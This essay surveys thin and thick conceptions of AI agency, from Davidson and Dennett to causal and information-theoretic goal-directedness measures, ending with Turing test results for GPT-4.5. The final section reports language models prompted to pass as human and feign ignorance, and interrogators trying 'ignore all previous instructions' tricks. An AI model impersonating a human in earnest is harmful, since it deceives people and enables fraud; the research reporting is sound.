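# Thin and thick conceptions of AI agency: the Turing test, embodiment and stable representational commitments as criteria

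## What counts as an agent, and what makes a conception thin or thick

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. Someone who raises a hand to greet a friend is acting, but someone whose hand jerks upwards because a magnetic pulse has stimulated their brain is not. Almost everyone accepts that healthy adult humans are agents, and most people would add dogs and crows, but people disagree about other cases. Artificial intelligence has made this disagreement more pressing, because engineers now routinely call their programs "agents" while some philosophers deny that any existing program acts.

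Whether a chatbot or a bacterium counts as an agent depends on the criterion used. Suppose the chatbot's conversation partner mistakes it for a human, and the bacterium is swimming towards sugar. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. It has no body, and whether it believes anything it writes is an open question. The bacterium cannot converse, but it has a body, which it feeds and repairs, and its swimming helps keep it alive. Only the chatbot is an agent if the criterion is human-like conversation, and only the bacterium is if the criterion is a living body. If agency requires lasting beliefs and goals, the bacterium probably doesn't qualify and the chatbot needs closer study.

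### The philosopher's agent and the textbook's agent

Philosophers usually start from the standard theory of action, which grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* describes. On this theory, an event is an intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions make sense of it from the agent's point of view and also cause it in the right way. When a woman flips a switch to get light, her desire for light and her belief that the switch will provide it are her reason for the movement and also cause it. If the light also alerts a burglar, she has done that too, but not intentionally. An agent, then, is a being organised so that its mental states would cause the right movements in this way.

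The words "in the right way" are needed because of cases like Davidson's climber. He is holding another man on a rope and intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His mental state has caused the movement he intended, yet he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and nobody has found a generally accepted way to rule such chains out. So even a full inventory of a machine's internal states would not settle whether it acts, because one would also have to know how those states lead to what it does.

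Authors of AI textbooks start somewhere else. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A percept is what the sensors deliver at a given moment. The agent's behaviour is a function

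f : P* → A

which assigns an action from the set A to every possible sequence of percepts, P*. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there; if there is, it sucks, and if not, it moves to the other square. One could write the whole function out as a table. The "agent program" is a separate matter: it is whatever code, running on whatever machine, computes the function, and many different programs can compute the same one. The definition therefore fixes what the system does and leaves its insides open. It also takes the notion of acting for granted, which is the very thing the standard theory tries to explain.

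Such definitions can be very wide. *Agents*, a section from the first edition of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, lists the wind and gravity alongside dogs and people. The second edition, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples ranging from worms and thermostats to countries, and adds, "We judge an agent by its actions."

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, reads Russell and Norvig's book as starting from an undefended premise that artificial systems can act. This seems a little harsh, because in the earlier edition, at least, they call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else. They note that a pocket calculator that displays 4 after someone types "2 + 2 =" fits their definition, but that describing it as an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. Readers go wrong when they take a label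 meant for analysis as a finding about the system. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would prevent this by having AI researchers adopt a narrower sense of the word, closer to the one in the philosophy of action.

Narrowing the concept of agency also has a drawback. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who begin with human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler kinds. Davidson held that only creatures with language have the relevant beliefs and desires, which excludes infants as well as bacteria.

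### Thin and thick

Under a thin conception of agency, any system with the right pattern of behaviour is an agent, whatever produces that behaviour. A thick conception also requires something about the system's make-up, such as a body or lasting beliefs and goals. "Thick" here means demanding, and is unrelated to the "thick ethical concepts" of moral philosophy, such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate.

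The closest published match is Wong's contrast between behavioural and architectural approaches. The behavioural approach relies only on what a system does, as a field biologist must when meeting a new species. The architectural approach starts from clear cases of agents and looks for the mechanisms that enable them to act, much as physiology does. Wong criticises both. People attribute agency far too readily from behaviour, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944, when viewers described moving geometrical figures as if they had intentions. Architectural accounts tend to build in features of humans and animals without showing that no other design would work.

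Wong's deeper objection to thin views is that people would withdraw a judgement of agency if they found nothing suitable behind the behaviour, however strict the behavioural test had been. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) supports this objection by noting that systems can behave alike outwardly but differ greatly in mechanism. That is true, but a defender of a thin view can still ask why the difference should matter to agency. Requiring something suitable behind the behaviour also leaves open what counts as suitable.

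Whether the standard theory is thin or thick depends on what having a belief involves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. If a system has beliefs whenever this kind of prediction succeeds, the standard theory is thin, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is then no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. But most defenders of the theory are realists, who hold that a system has beliefs only if it contains the right internal states with the right content. It is far from obvious whether any artificial system does.

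Computer scientists had a version of the contrast thirty years ago. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with humans, through some kind of language
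- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals

The stronger notion adds that people conceive of or build the system using concepts they more often apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

The weak and stronger notions do not quite line up with thin and thick. Autonomy, which belongs to the weak notion, already includes control over an internal state. And a system can satisfy the stronger notion merely because its designers think of it as having beliefs, which need not reflect how it works inside. Wooldridge and Jennings knew how easily such descriptions can be applied. They repeat an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The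 description is consistent with everything the switch does, but it is useless because we understand the mechanism well enough to do without it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also put a light switch near the bottom of the range. Theirs is motion-sensitive and shares with a single nerve cell the minimal feature of starting a fixed response to a stimulus. They doubt that anyone thinks of either as having much agency.

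### Three criteria

A criterion is a standard for deciding whether a system is an agent. Three criteria from largely separate literatures have drawn particular attention.

The Turing test is the thin criterion. A judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to deal with the question of whether machines can think, not whether they are agents. Wong explains that people extend it to agency because thinking is something one does, so a system that really thinks is already an agent of a kind. That inference is open to doubt, because some thoughts simply occur to people, and the philosopher Galen Strawson has argued that thoughts are hardly ever actions. Alfred Mele replies that a person who makes a decision usually intends to settle a question, and that this is enough to make the deciding an action. A simpler argument for linking the test to agency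 is that holding a conversation looks like doing something, whatever one believes about private thought. Language models have made the question a practical one, since judges in one 2024 experiment took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time.

Embodiment is a thick criterion, but the word covers three different conditions:

- **Sensors and motors in the physical world.** Poole and Mackworth use the term this way in *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, where an embodied agent is one with a physical body, such as a robot, in contrast to programs that act only in an information space.
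- **A closed loop of sensing and acting.** What the system does changes what it senses next, and what it senses changes what it does. The loop need not run through the physical world. Russell and Norvig count keystrokes and network packets as sensory input, and they think the internet rivals the physical world in complexity as an environment.
- **A living body that maintains itself.** On the views that require this, an organism's goals are its own because pursuing them helps to keep it alive.

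The bacterium meets all three conditions. A warehouse robot that steers by its cameras has the physical equipment and the loop but no metabolism. A program that trades shares and reacts to the prices it has moved has only the loop. Sensors and motors do not guarantee a loop, since a factory arm might repeat a fixed movement while its camera records footage that never affects it. An argument that agency needs a living body therefore does not support the claim that a language model would become an agent if engineers installed it in a robot.

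The remaining criterion is stable representational commitment. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. A stable representational commitment is a belief-like or goal-like representation that persists across contexts, guides inference and action, and changes in response to evidence but not to mere pressure. Suppose a man tells one friend that a bridge is unsafe, tells another, who seems to want reassurance, that it is sound, and then walks across it. It would be hard to say what he believes. If he instead changed his mind after reading an engineer's report, that would be some evidence that he had held a belief.

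Parts of this criterion have a long history in the philosophy of action. Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe stressed that an agent must be able to use its beliefs and desires as premises in reasoning about what to do. Michael Bratman's work on planning gives a reason to require stability, since a plan for next year can guide someone only if it lasts until then. Many defenders of living-body views reject the requirement because they hold that a bacterium pursues its goal without representing it, and that much skilled human activity, such as improvising jazz, also works without representations. The thick criteria can therefore conflict with each other as sharply as either conflicts with the Turing test.

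### What a criterion can establish

A criterion for agency may be proposed as a necessary condition, a sufficient condition or evidence. Every agent must meet a necessary condition, and anything that meets a sufficient condition is an agent. Evidence only makes agency more or less likely. For example, oxygen is necessary for a kitchen fire, but most kitchens contain oxygen and no fire. A visible flame is sufficient to establish that there is a fire, though a fire can also smoulder without one. A ringing smoke alarm is evidence of a fire, but burnt toast can also set it off.

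The Turing test would make a poor necessary condition for agency, because dogs are agents and cannot pass it. It has to serve as a sufficient condition or as evidence, and a machine that passes will convince only those who already accept it as one or the other. Embodiment usually appears as a necessary condition, so lacking a body is supposed to rule a system out, although having one proves little. Authors do not always distinguish necessary from sufficient conditions. Wooldridge and Jennings write that being an intentional system, one whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs and desires, seems necessary for being an agent, and they ask whether it is also sufficient. They then quote a thesis whose author could find no unified account of anything further, which is weak evidence that nothing further is required. Within a few lines they define an agent as a system that the intentional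 stance describes most conveniently.

Agency should be kept separate from intelligence, consciousness and moral responsibility. In *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) count anything that acts in an environment as an agent, but say it acts intelligently only if it meets further conditions, such as learning from experience. Whether there is anything it is like to be a system is also a different question from whether it acts, although some philosophers think agency depends on consciousness. Moral responsibility appears to require more than agency. A dog chasing a ball is plausibly an agent, but few people would hold it morally responsible. Many people regard free will as a precondition for responsibility, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats intentional agency as one of three conditions for free will, along with having alternative courses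 of action and having control over which one is taken.

Researchers still debate thin and thick conceptions of agency, though not always under those names. On 22 May 2026 IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, held a symposium of philosophers and computer scientists. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the organisers asked the final panel whether externally observed behaviour is enough to call an artificial system an agent, or whether one needs access to its internal states and mechanisms. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people use AI, answered that neither is enough, because an artefact gets its purposes from outside. In her view, the origin of those purposes matters, and inspecting the finished machine might not reveal it. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran, who holds that agents must actively maintain themselves, described current AI as intelligence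 without agency. Three years earlier, Luciano Floridi had described much the same technology as agency without human-like intelligence.

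## The thermostat and the thinnest criterion, goal-directed behaviour

A household thermostat consists of little more than a temperature sensor and a switch. It turns the heating on when the room drops below a set temperature, say 20 degrees, and off when the room is warm enough. It reliably brings about a particular result and compensates for disturbances such as an open window. If goal-directed behaviour is sufficient for agency, the thermostat seems to be an agent.

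Goal-directed behaviour is a thinner criterion than the Turing test, because a system can steer towards a goal without being able to converse. One can accept that a thermostat counts as an agent under this criterion, or conclude that the criterion is too weak. Either way, one first needs to know what makes behaviour goal-directed.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's answer starts from prediction. He describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its designers made it for, which is how most people know that an alarm clock will ring at seven. The intentional stance has four steps:

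1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Suppose a room is at 17 degrees, and we treat its thermostat as believing that the room is too cold, wanting it to be at 20 degrees, and believing that closing the switch will warm it. We would predict that the thermostat will close the switch, and we would be right. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that being predictable in this way, reliably and extensively enough, is all there is to having beliefs. List quotes a later version, on which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance is, by definition, an intentional system".

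The intentional stance predicts a system usefully when its predictions would be hard to get otherwise, and voluminously when it yields many of them. The thermostat does badly on both counts, since the design stance predicts its behaviour equally well and the device can do only two things. Dennett nevertheless counts it as a minimal case. He imagines improving it bit by bit, with a camera that can spot shivering occupants, an ear so that someone can tell it the room is cold, and the ability to order fuel from the cheapest supplier. An engineer could connect the original device to a water tank, and its states would then concern the water. As the improved device gains more connections to the world, fewer interpretations of its states fit. Dennett finds no point in this progression at which real belief suddenly begins.

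In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition", which allows an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only where it groups together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that these have in common and the rest of its behaviour lacks. They belong together because the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The ordinary thermostat has one way of detecting cold and one response to it, so a description of the switch covers everything that talk of wanting covers. It therefore fails Bennett's condition, though the version that orders fuel might pass. The condition is slightly thicker than Dennett's, because applying it requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

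Dennett's formula also seems to make agency depend on who is doing the predicting. List expects many readers to find this hard to accept, so he treats success from the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it is not the ability to drive. The evidence is especially strong when no other kind of explanation works, much as physicists believe in gravity because they cannot explain the motion of bodies well without it. By this standard, there is little reason to call the thermostat an agent.

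List's revision makes agency less dependent on the observer, but if successful prediction is only evidence of agency, agency must consist in something else. List describes an intentional agent as acting on beliefs and desires, which he defines as representations of how things are and how they should be. That is arguably a claim about the system's make-up. If so, he has kept Dennett's method but given up the thin conception behind it.

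### Agency without intelligence

Floridi and J. W. Sanders offered a different thin account in a 2004 paper on the morality of artificial agents. They argued that whether something is an agent depends on the level of description used. At that level, it must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, none of which requires a mind. It is interactive if it and its environment act on each other, autonomous if it can change its own state without a direct outside cause, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it behaves.

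Whether a system appears adaptable depends on the level of description. A smart thermostat, for example, might learn when a household gets up. Someone who watches it for one evening sees it follow a fixed rule, while someone who watches it for a month sees the rule change in response to the household and so sees an adaptable system. A programmer who reads the code again sees a fixed rule, this time for learning.

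In 2023 Floridi applied his notion of agency to ChatGPT and similar systems. He claimed that engineers had separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand or reflect, and that large language models are therefore agents without intelligence. Van Lier objects that such a model does not produce meaningful text by itself. A user has to write a suitable prompt, check the result and ask for corrections, all of which takes understanding. In her view, the model and the user act together as a "collaborative agent", which is not without intelligence.

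This shows that intelligence was involved at some point, but the model's own part could still count as action. A sheepdog acts even when it follows a shepherd's commands. The objection is also weaker for a language agent, a system that runs a language model in a loop with memory and tools, if nobody checks each step.

Van Lier also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too wide. Floridi and Sanders first define an agent as anything that initiates a change in its environment or exerts power on it, which they note puts a man called Jan on a par with an earthquake. Van Lier replies that "agent" then means little more than "cause", so that all the explanation has to come from adjectives such as "rational" or "moral". She is right about this first definition, but the conditions of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability narrow it considerably, since an earthquake does not obviously change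 the rules by which it behaves.

Her own proposal is that an agent is something that things can be up to. An animal has to eat, for example, but it settles when to eat and where to look for food. An agent in this sense has stable patterns of behaviour, shaped by its nature, history and environment, but can always depart from them. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) develops the idea by characterising autonomy through the factors that restrict it. An ordinary thermostat never departs from its pattern, so it is presumably not an agent on this view. However, van Lier allows that the randomness in how language models choose words might satisfy her description, and a thermostat with a loose wire would then seem to satisfy it too. To exclude the loose wire, one would have to explain what it is for the system, rather than chance, to settle what happens, which is most of the original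 problem.

### A causal test

A rock can block a pipe and stop the water, but nobody thinks it is trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the available information. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price. The rock does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

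They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. The experimenter now changes how the world works and lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. If the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that is after cheese should start going left. It should also start going left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose. If the mouse adapts in these ways, it is an agent.

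The method can also distinguish a goal from a means. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a shorter account by the same team, explains that if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. It had responded to the ice only because its position affected its chances of getting the cheese.

The thermostat fails this test. Suppose an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, which comes on when the thermostat closes its switch. The thermostat will still close the switch in cold rooms and make them colder. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding successful actions. Here too, they consider the training process an agent, but generally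 not the finished program, because it no longer adapts.

Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight, since simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them. But it also makes the criterion for agency rather easy to meet. The thermostat's designers are already agents, so a system that includes them will unsurprisingly adapt. A rock together with the plumber who chose it to block a pipe would pass for the same reason. The test may also exclude too much when applied to a system alone. An insect with a rigid instinct might carry on when its actions no longer had their usual effects, though many people would still say that it acts.

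The test is still thin, because it requires only observing what the system does when circumstances change, not inspecting its internal states. Including changed circumstances makes it stricter than any test that looks only at what a system actually does, which the rock could pass by accident.

### Goal-directedness in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

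To calculate it, one first writes down a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average level of utility that the system could achieve, one then finds the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Any further regularity would be an assumption that the goal does not justify. The result is a family of predicted policies for pursuing the goal with different degrees of competence. Finally, one picks the member of the family that best predicts the system's actual policy, π:

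MEG(π) = max E [ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here π* ranges over the family, d is the option chosen, s is the information available, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose that a room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and that a thermostat makes a single choice between turning the heating on and turning it off. The utility is +1 if the choice brings the room closer to the set temperature and −1 if it does not. A worn thermostat chooses correctly 80% of the time, in cold and warm rooms alike. Each policy in the family chooses correctly with some probability q, so its average score as a prediction is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log (1 − q). This is highest when q = 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the highest value is −H(0.8), where

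H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a choice that goes one way with probability p. Random guessing scores log₂ ½ = −1. The worn thermostat's goal-directedness is therefore

1 − H(0.8) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues work through the same case with a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time. They get 0.19, which equals 0.28 bits, because they use natural logarithms. A thermostat that always chooses correctly scores 1 bit, and one that in effect flips a coin scores 0. A thermostat stuck on also scores 0. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but it is right only half the time, and supposing that it wants a comfortable room does not help to predict what it does.

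A miswired thermostat that always makes the wrong choice has a MEG of 1 bit, the same as a perfect one. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they note that one could give such systems a negative score instead. When the engineer swaps the heater for a cooler, a perfect thermostat starts always making the wrong choice, but its MEG remains 1 bit, the highest possible score for a single two-way choice. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, the same swap shows that the thermostat is not an agent, so the two formal accounts of goal-directedness disagree about the simplest case.

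The disagreement is less troubling if MEG measures evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options. A thermostat that makes 1,000 two-way choices can score up to 1,000 bits, whereas a person making one choice among eight options can score at most 3 bits. This doesn't mean the thermostat is more of an agent, only that there are more choices in which to observe that its behaviour isn't random.

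In small experiments, MacDermott and colleagues applied the measure to a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower its score. When they made the task easier by enlarging the target area, an agent that followed the best route also scored lower for the designers' goal, because success was now weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. Its score stayed high, however, when the program could search for the goal that fitted best. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching just those squares predicted its behaviour better. The measure can therefore give a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the designers set.

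### Too many agents, and too many observers

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures like MEG count too much behaviour as goal-directed. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander about, so random movement looks the same as the best pursuit of the goal. The same is true if the cheese is a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. These examples are a limited objection, because MEG is 0 in both. When a choice makes no difference to the utility, the most random policy is to guess, so no behaviour can score above 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the maximum, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it only means that none of the behaviour is evidence of the goal.

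The thermostat is harder to dismiss because it scores high. One response is that agency comes in degrees. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, which has very few options and can control only its heater. On this view, calling the thermostat an agent is harmless as long as nobody treats it like a person. This works well enough for a theory of goal-directedness, but "agent" then no longer distinguishes acting from merely being affected, and drawing that distinction was the reason for asking what counts as an agent.

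Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take four conditions from earlier theories: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that one can tell whether a system meets any of these conditions only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer has to make.

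The thermostat's boundary might include the heater or leave it out. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables one puts in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour is consistent with a utility function that values all outcomes equally. Adaptation is hard to judge in a learning thermostat, because whether its rule changes depends on what counts as the rule.

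The same objection applies to MEG. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system gets the highest score if one measures its goal-directedness with respect to its own actions, because some utility function will always reward exactly those actions. Measuring a language model against the text it produces would therefore reveal very little. They avoid the problem by choosing target variables that exclude the actions, but this still requires someone to choose the variables.

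Agency depends on a frame of reference, as the speed of a train does, but once the frame is fixed, both are matters of fact. Given the room, the options and the utility function, a coin-flipping thermostat cannot score more than 0. The Alignment Forum post accepts frame-dependence in this sense. It describes a Mr Jones whose only choice, in the post's model, is whether to turn on his sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in that model, although he can still walk around his garden. Both statements are true because they concern different sets of options.

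Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain, which is Dennett's standard of usefulness. If that standard is defensible, "arbitrary" seems too strong. Supposing that a rock wants to convince people it is a rock, for example, predicts nothing about the rock that its shape and weight don't already predict. Abel and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument is informal, and they leave a rigorous definition of a frame and a proof for later work. Defenders of living-body views would add that an organism maintains its own boundary, so no observer has to draw one for it.

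Dennett replies that the patterns are real, even though only someone who takes the intentional stance will notice them. In the essay, reprinted in *The intentional stance*, he imagines a Martian who can predict every movement of every particle on Earth. A human overhears a woman on the telephone asking her husband to bring home a bottle of wine, and predicts that he will arrive with one. The Martian makes the same prediction after an enormous calculation and cannot see how the human did it. The husband could have taken countless routes, and nearly all would have ended with him bringing home the wine. A Martian who overlooked this pattern would miss something about the world as well as about how humans describe it.

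This reply works better for husbands than for thermostats, because the thermostat's pattern is simple enough to capture without mentioning wants. It also doesn't settle exactly which goal a pattern serves, and Rajcic and Søgaard are most persuasive on this point. A mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. Likewise, the thermostat's goal might be a room at 20 degrees or a sensor at 20 degrees. Both goals fit its normal behaviour equally well. Holding a warm hand over the sensor on a cold day separates them, because the heating goes off while the room stays cold. But finer distinctions always remain, and some rival goals may call for the same behaviour in every circumstance anyone could test. In those cases, a defender of a thin conception can say that there is no fact about which goal the system has.

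Evidence of goals beyond behaviour has to come from inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this to show that systems do not encode goals directly, since many different arrangements of weights can do the same job. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because the networks were only sorting data points, which is hardly a goal in the relevant sense, and goals are difficult to detect in raw weights. MacDermott and colleagues are more hopeful that researchers could identify a network's goals by reverse-engineering what it has learned, but in 2024 they still considered behavioural methods more practical.

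## GPT-4.5 in the Turing test

In the first version of the game Turing introduced in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a digital computer and let a person of either sex take the woman's place. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to discuss, and proposed asking instead whether some computer could do well in this game.

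A computer does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman. In the same paper, Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure is part of a prediction, not the criterion, though many people treat it as the pass mark.

### The experiment

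In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) compared four systems with people. Their results first appeared in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had two chat windows, one for a person and one for a machine, and could send messages of up to 300 characters to each. After at most five minutes, the interrogator said which witness they thought was human and gave their confidence and reasons. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, because instant replies would have given it away. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which typically lasted about four minutes and contained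 eight messages.

Three of the systems were large language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows handwritten rules. Each language model received a prompt explaining that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. The prompt also included recent news and facts that any participant would know, such as which psychology courses were running. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA were also told to respond like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. The results are therefore better evidence of what these models could do with good coaching than of how they usually come across.

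The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

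If interrogators cannot tell a machine from a person, they should judge the machine to be the human about half the time. They would also do so if they were guessing, so the test included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human significantly less than half the time in both groups, so they were not merely guessing. LLaMA's win rate with the persona was not significantly below 50% in either group. GPT-4.5's win rate with the persona was significantly above 50% in both, which means that interrogators usually mistook the real person for the machine.

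ELIZA's results also show how easy the test would be if Turing's 70% were the pass mark, because a machine would need to win only 30% of its games. GPT-4.5 would pass without a persona, and ELIZA came within three percentage points of passing among the online participants.

The three-party form is harder for a machine than the two-party form, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. A two-party interrogator has nobody to compare the witness with and might call every witness human, or none. In one such test, interrogators took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt. *Who are you?* reports that they recognised real people as human 66% of the time, so GPT-4's result is hard to count as a pass.

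Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games with 205 online participants, each lasting 15 minutes instead of five. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Using the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMA won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant, but even with the extra time, interrogators were no better than chance at identifying the human.

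Later tests have been smaller or differently designed. According to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), an OpenAI model passed in Finnish in May 2026, in a test that 36 people completed. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, each acting as both judge and respondent, and some of the models passed for human. Passing may be harder in speech, as human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time.

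Language models are poor judges in the Turing test. *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report in Qubit, describes a study at Université Paris Cité in which seven models from 2025 acted as interrogators. They caught only 3 of 49 AI witnesses that had minimal instructions to act human, and none that had a detailed persona. They also recognised real people in 123 of 140 games, but a judge that called nearly everyone human would get similar results. A pass is therefore evidence only to the extent that the judge can detect a failure, and the ELIZA results showed that the human interrogators in San Diego and online could do so.

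### What the interrogators noticed

Turing imagined interrogators asking for poems, sums and chess moves. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking what the witness did for a living or had done that day, and probed opinions, emotions or sense of humour in half of all games. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, including typos, or the flow of the conversation, and many said they could just tell.

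The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried tricks like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people did this, and those who did may simply have been better at the game. Knowing about language models or frequently using chatbots did not help. Verdicts were also more accurate than average when interrogators based them on the witness not knowing something. A machine that answers every question correctly reveals that it is a machine, so it has to appear more ignorant than it is to do well.

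A witness could thus seem human without seeming intelligent. ELIZA won as many games as GPT-4o partly because some interrogators thought no AI would be so rude or sarcastic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly, how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and defies their idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can beat real people at seeming human. The real people were being themselves, and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted teenager. The same machine might also start losing once people's expectations of AI change.

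Jones and Bergen describe the test in practical terms as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. This matters a great deal for fraud and for jobs that consist of short conversations. But one thing can replace another without working the same way. Passengers might not notice if a recording replaced a station announcer, even though the recording does not announce anything on its own initiative.

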